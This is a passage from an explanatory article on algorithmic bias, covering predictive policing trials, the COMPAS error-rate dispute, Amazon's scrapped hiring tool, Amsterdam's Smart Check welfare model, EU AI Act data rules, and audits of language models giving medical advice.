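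The racial mix of arrests inside the boxes did not change significantly either (P = 0.40), but there were few arrests to compare. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was 70% on the analyst's days and 76% on the algorithm's. That difference of 6 percentage points had a margin of error of about 11, so the trial could have missed a substantial shift.

The trial could not have detected some effects, however many arrests it counted. It compared the algorithm with analysts who also worked from police information, so it would have missed any bias the two shared. Brantingham and colleagues state that the results do not show whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests make up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback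 loop, because the two methods took turns in the same streets and any incidents that patrols found entered the same records.

The trial is good evidence that forecasts based on reported property crime did not sharply change who was arrested across a division. It does not contradict the Oakland simulation, which used different data. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

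### The COMPAS dispute

When a system scores individuals, people who agree on the data can also disagree about what makes a score fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that courts in Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with what happened over the next two years and counts any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

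| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: share of higher-risk defendants who were re-arrested | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of those not re-arrested who had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those re-arrested who had a low score | 28% | 48% |

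ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the score's precision, since a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was also well calibrated by race, as the health-risk score was for cost.

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that cannot normally occur together. For any group, the four percentages satisfy

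false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. If a score has equal precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal between the groups unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

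A hypothetical score has 60% precision and a 35% false negative rate for both Black and white defendants. Among 100 Black defendants, 51 are re-arrested, and the score flags 33 of them as higher-risk. At 60% precision, it must flag 55 people in total, including 22 of the 49 who are not re-arrested, a false positive rate of 45%. Among 100 white defendants, 39 are re-arrested, and the score flags 25 of them. It flags 42 people in total, including 17 of the 61 who are not re-arrested, a false positive rate of 28%. The rate is higher for the group with the higher base rate because that group has more false positives and fewer people who are not re-arrested.

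A court can choose which measure to equalise, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculates that if the false positive rate and precision for Black defendants both matched those for white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise to about 70%. If a high score brought a harsher penalty, the unequal error rates would give Black defendants longer sentences on average than white defendants, both among people later re-arrested and among those who are not. Equalising only one of the error rates could narrow one of these gaps and widen the other, so she suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using separate cut-offs.

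### Both sides measured re-arrest

The dispute was about how to compare error rates, but both sides counted a new arrest as a new offence. ProPublica based its definition on Northpointe's guide and an earlier study by the company. Chouldechova warns that if police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups, any such comparison may mislead.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of each group reoffend, and police arrest 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in the Florida data, even though both groups reoffend equally often. As with recorded rates of illness, the data alone cannot establish whether the difference is real. The identity cannot settle this either, because it holds for any outcome used in it.

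The base rates also contain a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica applied its two-year limit to people who were not re-arrested but not to those who were, and so kept over 40% too many re-arrested people. Correcting this lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But precision depends on the base rate, and with the same error rates, the identity implies that overall precision falls from 61% to about 52%, meaning that nearly half of the defendants rated higher-risk were not re-arrested.

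### When an extra input makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a model is trained on a biased proxy, such as arrest for crime, an added input can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime. Developers often include every input they have because they expect training to ignore the useless ones. With a biased proxy, this can make the crime forecast worse.

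Two hypothetical districts each have 100 people who offend often and 100 who offend rarely, and their habits don't change from year to year. In the heavily policed district, officers arrest 80% of the frequent offenders and 40% of the infrequent ones each year. In the lightly policed district, they arrest 20% and 5%. Of the people arrested last year, 67% are frequent offenders in the first district (80 of 120) and 80% in the second (20 of 25), so an arrest is stronger evidence of frequent offending where arrests are less common.

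A model that predicts next year's arrests from last year's gives everyone with an arrest the same score. If the developer adds the district as an input, the score becomes 67% for people with an arrest in the heavily policed district and 17% for those in the other district. These scores are accurate for arrests, but they rank the two groups in the wrong order for offending. Across all 400 people, adding the district lowers the AUC for identifying the frequent offenders from 0.64 to 0.57.

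Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model is linear in the added input, leaving that input out improves predictions of the true outcome when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it tends to rise with the proxy and fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. But nobody can check how the input relates to the true outcome without data on that outcome.

The researchers illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Their simpler model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and their larger model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since true offending was unknown, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler model was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The larger model was better if they were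 sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The study therefore shows that a better forecast of arrests does not justify including location, but it does not establish that courts should exclude it.

The researchers could check the true outcome for the health-risk score. They used a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

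### Police use and the law in 2025 and 2026

The EU's AI Act bans assessments of a person's risk of offending that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime remains legal, though the Act classes it as high-risk. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude place-based forecasts from the ban. The ban therefore does not cover the patrol forecasts in which Ensign and colleagues' feedback loop can arise.

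Britain is expanding police use of AI. In a 2025 report, Amnesty International UK found crime-prediction systems in almost three quarters of the country's police forces and said they were built with discriminatory data. The government is spending £4 million on an interactive map that should forecast theft, knife crime and other offences across England and Wales by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. It has also announced £115 million for police AI and automation, including a new national centre. In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) cites a count of more than 70 AI tools used by police in England and Wales and argues that forces introduced them without proper oversight.

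American rules vary by state. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, compare four of them. California's law covers reports that police officers write with AI, and Texas bars government bodies from using AI for social scoring. Felix and colleagues write that predictive tools "may" count as high-risk under Colorado's AI Act, and they advise police forces everywhere to set limits on predictive policing before a law requires it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to override some state AI laws, but Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* argues that the order leaves state laws on police use of AI intact.

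Federal agencies also use data other than crime records. A 404 Media investigation, quoted in a September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive, found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

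## A hiring tool and a welfare check trained on past decisions

Arrest records show whom the police chose to stop. Employers and welfare offices keep similar records of the people they hired or investigated, and developers have trained models on those records to help choose whom to hire or investigate next.

In 2014 Amazon began building software that read CVs and gave each applicant one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that draws on five people familiar with the project, describes how it failed. The team trained its models on ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models treated men and women differently for software developer jobs and other technical posts. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates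 of two women's colleges.

Engineers edited the models to ignore these terms, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The models also favoured verbs that appear more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Apart from the bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon shut the project down. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, so nobody outside Amazon knows whether any woman missed out on a job because of it.

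### Why deleting sex leaves its stand-ins

An invented example shows why the edits were not enough. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally qualified women applied for jobs, and recruiters hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The developer removes sex from the data, but the word "women's" appears on 60 of the women's CVs and none of the men's. A model that uses only this word would estimate that those 60 women have a 10% chance of being hired and everyone else has an 18.5% chance.

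If the developer deletes that word too, the model can still learn part of the pattern from other words. If half of the men and a quarter of the women write "executed", the model estimates 18.9% for people who use the verb and 17.3% for people who don't. One verb makes little difference, but Amazon's models recognised some 50,000 terms, and many words together can identify an applicant's sex almost as well as if the applicant had stated it. A word that is 1.5 times as common on men's CVs as on women's multiplies the odds that the writer is a man by 1.5. Ten such words multiply the odds by about 58 if they occur independently.

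In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. The developer could remove every term that one sex uses more than the other, but some of those terms also describe real skills.

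Some stand-ins are less obvious than "women's". Rotterdam's model for checking welfare recipients used how well a person spoke Dutch, though not their nationality. In an answer to parliament published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official record, ministers noted the local audit office's warning that speaking ability can point indirectly to a person's origin. They added that indirect characteristics are harder to recognise than direct ones.

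### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now ask a general language model to rank applicants without training it on their own past hires. Researchers test these models by submitting the same CV under different names, and their results do not all favour the same groups. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports that models which match CVs to job descriptions favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%.

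In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had chatbot models score about 361,000 CVs. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models preferred Black over white candidates and women over men when the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models could also infer a candidate's group from a college affiliation, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Stand-ins like those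 in Amazon's tool can therefore favour the groups that tool marked down, which is just as unfair to a candidate from another group with the same CV. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the experiments do not establish where the preferences come from.

Tests with swapped names also don't show how a tool affects hiring in a real organisation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency using five years of the agency's real decisions, and notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still scarce.

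The main American court case concerns Workday, whose software handles job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, claims that the software blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

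More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. Applicants seldom know whether a model scored them, so they can't easily answer this last point without the company's records. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). The dispute is still about who may sue together, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

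### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Outsiders know Amazon's tool only through anonymous accounts, but Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of Smart Check, a model it had built to screen welfare applications. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published the results in June 2025.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile families who claimed childcare benefits and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city had a different aim. It wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

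When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late while they work. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check, a model, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports the city's forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

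The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", from the same family of readable models as the one that revealed the asthma pattern in pneumonia records. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes because they can stand in for ethnic background. It removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were referred to the investigators.

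### Errors known only for people under investigation

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because the records contain the answer only for people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. Nobody knows how many errors the other applications contained. For applicants with characteristics x, the model can learn

P(error | x, investigated)

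but the city needed P(error | x), the chance of an error among all such applicants. The two differ whenever caseworkers acted on something that the model's inputs leave out, such as a remark in an interview.

An invented example shows how this can skew a model. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 60 of whom made an error, so the true error rate is 6% in both. Caseworkers investigate members of A only on strong suspicion, so they check 50 people and find 40 errors. They investigate members of B on slight suspicion, checking 200 people and finding 50 errors. In the records of investigations, the error rate is 80% for A and 25% for B, and a model trained on them will rate A as much riskier than B. If the developer adds the applicants who weren't investigated and counts them as free of error, the rates become 4% for A and 5% for B, and B looks riskier.

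The labels that did exist were doubtful too. Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. For instance, caseworkers might have wrongly judged foreign applicants' files "investigation-worthy" more often than Dutch applicants'.

The records also exaggerated how common errors were. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of all applicants and half of the training cases really warranted investigation, and the groups differed in no other way, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. The city would have had to raise the cut-off to 0.93 for about half of the applicants scoring at the cut-off to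 warrant investigation.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version of the model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
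| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of the measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it considered an investigation without cause a burden that every group should bear equally.

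The false positive share is practical because the city could calculate it after investigating only the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing which of the others had made no error, and the city doesn't know this for people it never investigated. But the false positive share makes the gap look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, compared with 70% by the false positive rate.

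The measures give different results because, as the table's figures imply, the records classed about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, then among applicants whose files were in order, it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch, compared with 26% of the Dutch.

### Reweighting the records

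Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before automating them. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Selective labels may explain the contrast. If caseworkers investigated women and Dutch nationals on weaker suspicion, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and a model trained on the results would have learned to rate these groups as safer, as it did with the group compared with group A in the example.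 Lighthouse Reports did not test this explanation.

To reduce the bias by nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted in the average loss. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants had warranted investigation, weights of 0.83 for the 60 non-Western cases and 1.25 for the other 40 would make each set count as about 50. In the Western group, the 40 would get a weight of 1.25 and the other 60 a weight of 0.83. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains less in training from using inputs that stand in for nationality.

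The method makes the groups equal whether the original difference came from biased caseworkers or from real errors on the forms. On the earlier applications, Western and non-Western applicants ended up with nearly the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

Other gaps widened, including the difference in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also grew, but the city had not looked at parenthood. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in their true rates. This overstates the result that Chouldechova proved for court scores, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

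Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that a system could treat migrants equally overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each narrower group is harder to check because it has fewer members.

### The pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

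The gaps had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than before, and according to the journalists it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. That is to be expected when the training data contains too many "investigation-worthy" cases, and raising the cut-off would have been easy.

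Nobody has explained why the gaps reversed. The weights came from old investigations and may have overcorrected for nationality among ordinary applicants. But the city had not reweighted by sex, and that gap also reversed. The pilot was also small. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher would mean 98 of 800 women, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A higher rate of wrongful flags would make chance a less likely explanation.

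The city's own account, on the municipal research site openresearch.amsterdam, is milder. It says the final evaluation found fewer false positives and a model that "appeared to perform better than the old method", but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no side-by-side comparison. The journalists' figures are also limited, because privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. City staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals, and the tests did not fully reproduce the city's earlier results.

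In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Smart Check's entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, now has the status "out of use" but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

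### What the participants concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. He had a point, because the cut-off was plainly wrong and one short pilot could not show whether the model was biased. But more testing on flagged applicants would not have supplied the missing labels. The city would have to investigate people at random to get those, including people nobody suspects.

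The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so investigating 1,000 applicants at random would subject roughly 970 people who had committed no fraud to the scrutiny that Smart Check was supposed to spare them. To distinguish reliably between an error rate of 3% in one group and 4% in another, the city would need to check about 5,300 people from each group, and only around 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024.

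Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping it was also a choice, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and told the reporters, "We have always said that."

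In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city of Amsterdam described its safeguards against caseworkers' bias. A second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city neither asks for nor records applicants' religion or origin. The last measure may prevent some discrimination, but it also makes discrimination by origin harder to detect. The city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people from 2021 to 2023, but it did not sort them by type.

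A third view is that the city was trying to fix the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness belongs to a whole system of decisions, including the policy, the officials who apply it and the chance to appeal, and that looking for it in a model's error rates is a category error. Equalizing the rates of wrongful flags would not have settled whether home visits are a proportionate response to a faulty form, or how an applicant could contest a score. He writes that when governments wrongly accuse people of welfare fraud, the root cause is often flawed data combined with no opportunity to appeal.

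He makes a similar argument about hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the tools predict job performance. One program that assessed video interviews gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still be worthless. He calls fixing its bias "a bandage for a bandage", because he thinks employers adopt such software partly to avoid admitting that they do not know how to hire well.

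Amsterdam's experience supports much of this. The Participation Council objected in March 2022 that profiling every applicant to catch a small share of frauds was disproportionate, and adjusting the weights could not resolve that objection. De Zwart asked why the city did not build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending on wider access does more good than spending on a more accurate model.

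But the alderman also stopped because error rates exposed the caseworkers' bias. Narayanan regards fairness measures as diagnostics that can warn of trouble, and opposes treating them as constraints to satisfy. Amsterdam gained false confidence by using the false positive share as a target for reweighting, but using it to check live results worked. Narayanan also counts Amazon's decision to scrap its recruiting tool among the few cases where concern about discrimination led to an adequate remedy.

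Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud than to detect it.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, along with software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must document where the data came from, how they labelled it and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to lead to discrimination, including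 those that arise when a model's outputs influence its later inputs.

These duties apply directly to the faults in Smart Check's records. A developer would have to justify using 3,400 investigations to represent all applicants and relying on a caseworker's judgement of what counted as an error. But Article 10 does not set an acceptable level of bias or specify which of the four measures to use, so a city could comply and still face the same choice as Amsterdam.

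Checking for bias is difficult without data on the groups concerned, so the article, as adopted in 2024, also lets developers of high-risk systems exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex, age and nationality do not count as sensitive data here, so the exception matters most for a characteristic like ethnic origin, which Amsterdam does not record.

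The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

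## Language models that answer medical questions

Developers of large language models begin with trillions of words from websites, books and other documents, far more than anyone could check. Amsterdam, by comparison, trained its welfare model on about 3,400 files that city staff had chosen to investigate. Patients ask language models about their symptoms, and some hospitals use them to draft notes or judge how urgently someone needs care. According to Dataconomy (2026), OpenAI reported that roughly 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions.

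### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, the model reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If it gave probability q to the word that really came next, the loss for that word is −log q. Training lowers the average over all N words in the collection:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × [log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N]

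Nobody has to label the text, because each next word serves as the label. That label is what someone once wrote, which is a proxy for what is true or what would help the reader.

Suppose 100 training documents contain the phrase "antibiotics kill", followed by "bacteria" in 80 and "viruses" in 20. A model that gives "viruses" a probability of q and "bacteria" a probability of 1 − q has an average loss of −0.8 × log(1 − q) − 0.2 × log q, which is smallest when q is 0.2. If the model learns this value and samples the next word from its probabilities, it will make the false statement one time in five.

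The same rule gives language models most of their medical knowledge, because accurate text outnumbers false text on most well-covered subjects. The probabilities also depend on everything earlier in the passage, so a model can learn to continue a hospital leaflet differently from a forum post, and notes about one kind of patient differently from notes about another. The review *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology* reports that the clinicians' notes used in training contain stigmatising language that varies with patients' race and gender identity.

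After next-word training, developers train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings, so a bias in a finished chatbot could come from either stage. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recount that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had only next-word training, recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and gender. They conclude that a model can learn such a disparity from text, though this doesn't mean that current systems have it. The further training had not removed every error by 2023, when researchers asked four commercial chatbots nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four repeated some discredited beliefs about racial differences.

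### Same case, different patient

Researchers test medical models for bias much as they test models that read CVs, by changing only the description of the person. The largest such experiment came from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, with different patient backgrounds, and gave them to nine language models. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports a total of more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case.

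The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further tests for those with a low income. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than the comparison group. The paper reports that the models recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others. (The study's abstract instead compares the recommendations with how often an assessment was clinically indicated.) The patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for the number of comparisons.

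Some of these differences could have a medical reason. For example, a doctor may keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. But a patient's income doesn't indicate whether a head injury needs a scan. If richer patients get more scans in the text a model learns from, training it to predict the next word will reproduce that association, though the experiment did not trace the cause. The gaps also don't all amount to neglect. Black patients in the test got more urgent care, which would harm them if it led to an unnecessary procedure.

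Chance complicates such tests, because language models usually choose among likely words at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical model changed its decision in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests, and in 17.9% of pairs when the decision concerned controlled drugs. If an audit found different answers in 12% of pairs when the patient's race changed, but also in 9% of pairs when nothing changed, race could account for only about 3 percentage points. Random variation doesn't favour any group on average, so it cannot explain the consistent differences that Omar and colleagues found.

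### Newer models, smaller gaps

The Mount Sinai researchers called their results a snapshot, and tests of later models have mostly found smaller differences by race and sex. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026. The newest, Beam, had come out the month before, but the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were older and mostly small. Each model rated the pain of patients in written cases and decided whether to give them an opioid. Fourteen models judged 56 cases, and the other three judged only six of these. Young and Matthews varied the patients' race and sex, stating them in one set of prompts and implying them in another through names such as Emily Walsh or Jamal Washington. Models trained to be careful about race might do well when a prompt states it and less well when only a name suggests it.

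None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six comparisons remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often. Names made no clear difference either. The 50 clinician-written cases come from Q-Pain, the collection used earlier to find the disparities in GPT-2 and GPT-3, although the two studies asked the questions differently.

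The result is less certain for opioids than for pain ratings. For some groups and models, the data could not rule out a gap of up to about 16 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. The models also had to answer in a fixed format, and the researchers did not analyse the models' explanations.

Tests that use patients' names can easily mislead when the result depends on a single name. Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names. On average, the other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. A study that used only Greg Baker to represent white men could have reported a small bias against them.

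The answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in one DeepSeek model raised its pain ratings by almost 0.4 points and made it offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) found small but consistent effects of race and sex in newer models. In March 2026 they gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the race and sex in the accompanying notes. For Hispanic patients, GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was on average 0.052 points more invasive on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving one patient in 19 up one step. The researchers did not check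 which recommendations were right, and the three models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than expected by chance. Even adding a field that read "Race/Ethnicity: Not stated" changed some models' output.

Isolated significant results need the same caution. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested whether three models diagnosed from written descriptions with equal accuracy across racial groups. GPT-5 showed no significant differences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together showed four. The study made 108 such comparisons, and chance alone would make about five of them significant at the usual threshold.

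Recent papers can still test older models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found differences by race and sex in emergency triage, but it tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. But the reassuring tests of newer models mostly vary race and sex, whereas many of the gaps in the Mount Sinai results concerned income, housing and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews describe another audit that compared models' decisions with what happened to real patients. It found harmful changes in priority when a note mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

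### Same case, different wording

How patients write reveals something about them, even if they never state their background. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some of the messages came from a Reddit forum, and GPT-4 wrote others about cancer patients. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone anxious or dramatic, added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the whole message in capitals or lower case. Several of these changes represented a kind of patient, such as typing errors and extra spaces for people with limited English or little experience of computers.

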